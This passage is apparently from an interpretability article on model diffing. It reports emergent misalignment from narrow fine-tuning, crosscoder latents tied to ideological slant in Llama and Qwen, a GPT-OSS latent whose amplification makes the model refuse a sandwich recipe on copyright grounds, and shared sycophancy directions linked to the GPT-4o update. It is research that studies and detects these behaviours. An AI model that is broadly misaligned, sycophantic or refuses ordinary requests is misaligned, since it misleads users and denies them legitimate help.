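In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, unintentionally makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared SAE latents before and after such training and found several that represent personas, or characters the model can adopt. Steering with these latents could control the misbehaviour. If an SAE trained on the earlier model already contains such a latent, the narrow training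 probably made an existing persona more active rather than creating a new one.

### Models from different developers

Crosscoders can also compare models that share no training. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. An ordinary crosscoder favours latents that help reconstruct both models' activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, notes that nothing in the ordinary version's training makes a latent belong to only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the latents for each model and kept them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction.

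They found a latent exclusive to Qwen that controls alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party, and one exclusive to Llama that makes it assert American superiority. Over five training runs with different settings or random seeds, the first appeared every time and the second four times. In another pair of models, they found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned it up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using the method to find candidates to test.

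The results suggest that Llama and Qwen share some representation of sycophancy. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a sycophancy vector for Llama from contrasting examples, found the crosscoder's shared latents closest to it, and combined the corresponding Qwen directions into a new vector. Steering Qwen with this vector produced replies very similar to those of the steered Llama. None of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector, so no single latent in this dictionary represents sycophancy as the vector does.

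Both models had been through post-training, so the shared directions could come from similar pretraining text, similar assistant training, or both. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where any of the features come from. They suggest that model diffing could have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. OpenAI would only have needed to compare the new version with the previous one to do that, but it would have needed checkpoints from before and after each change in training to trace the sycophancy to a particular change.
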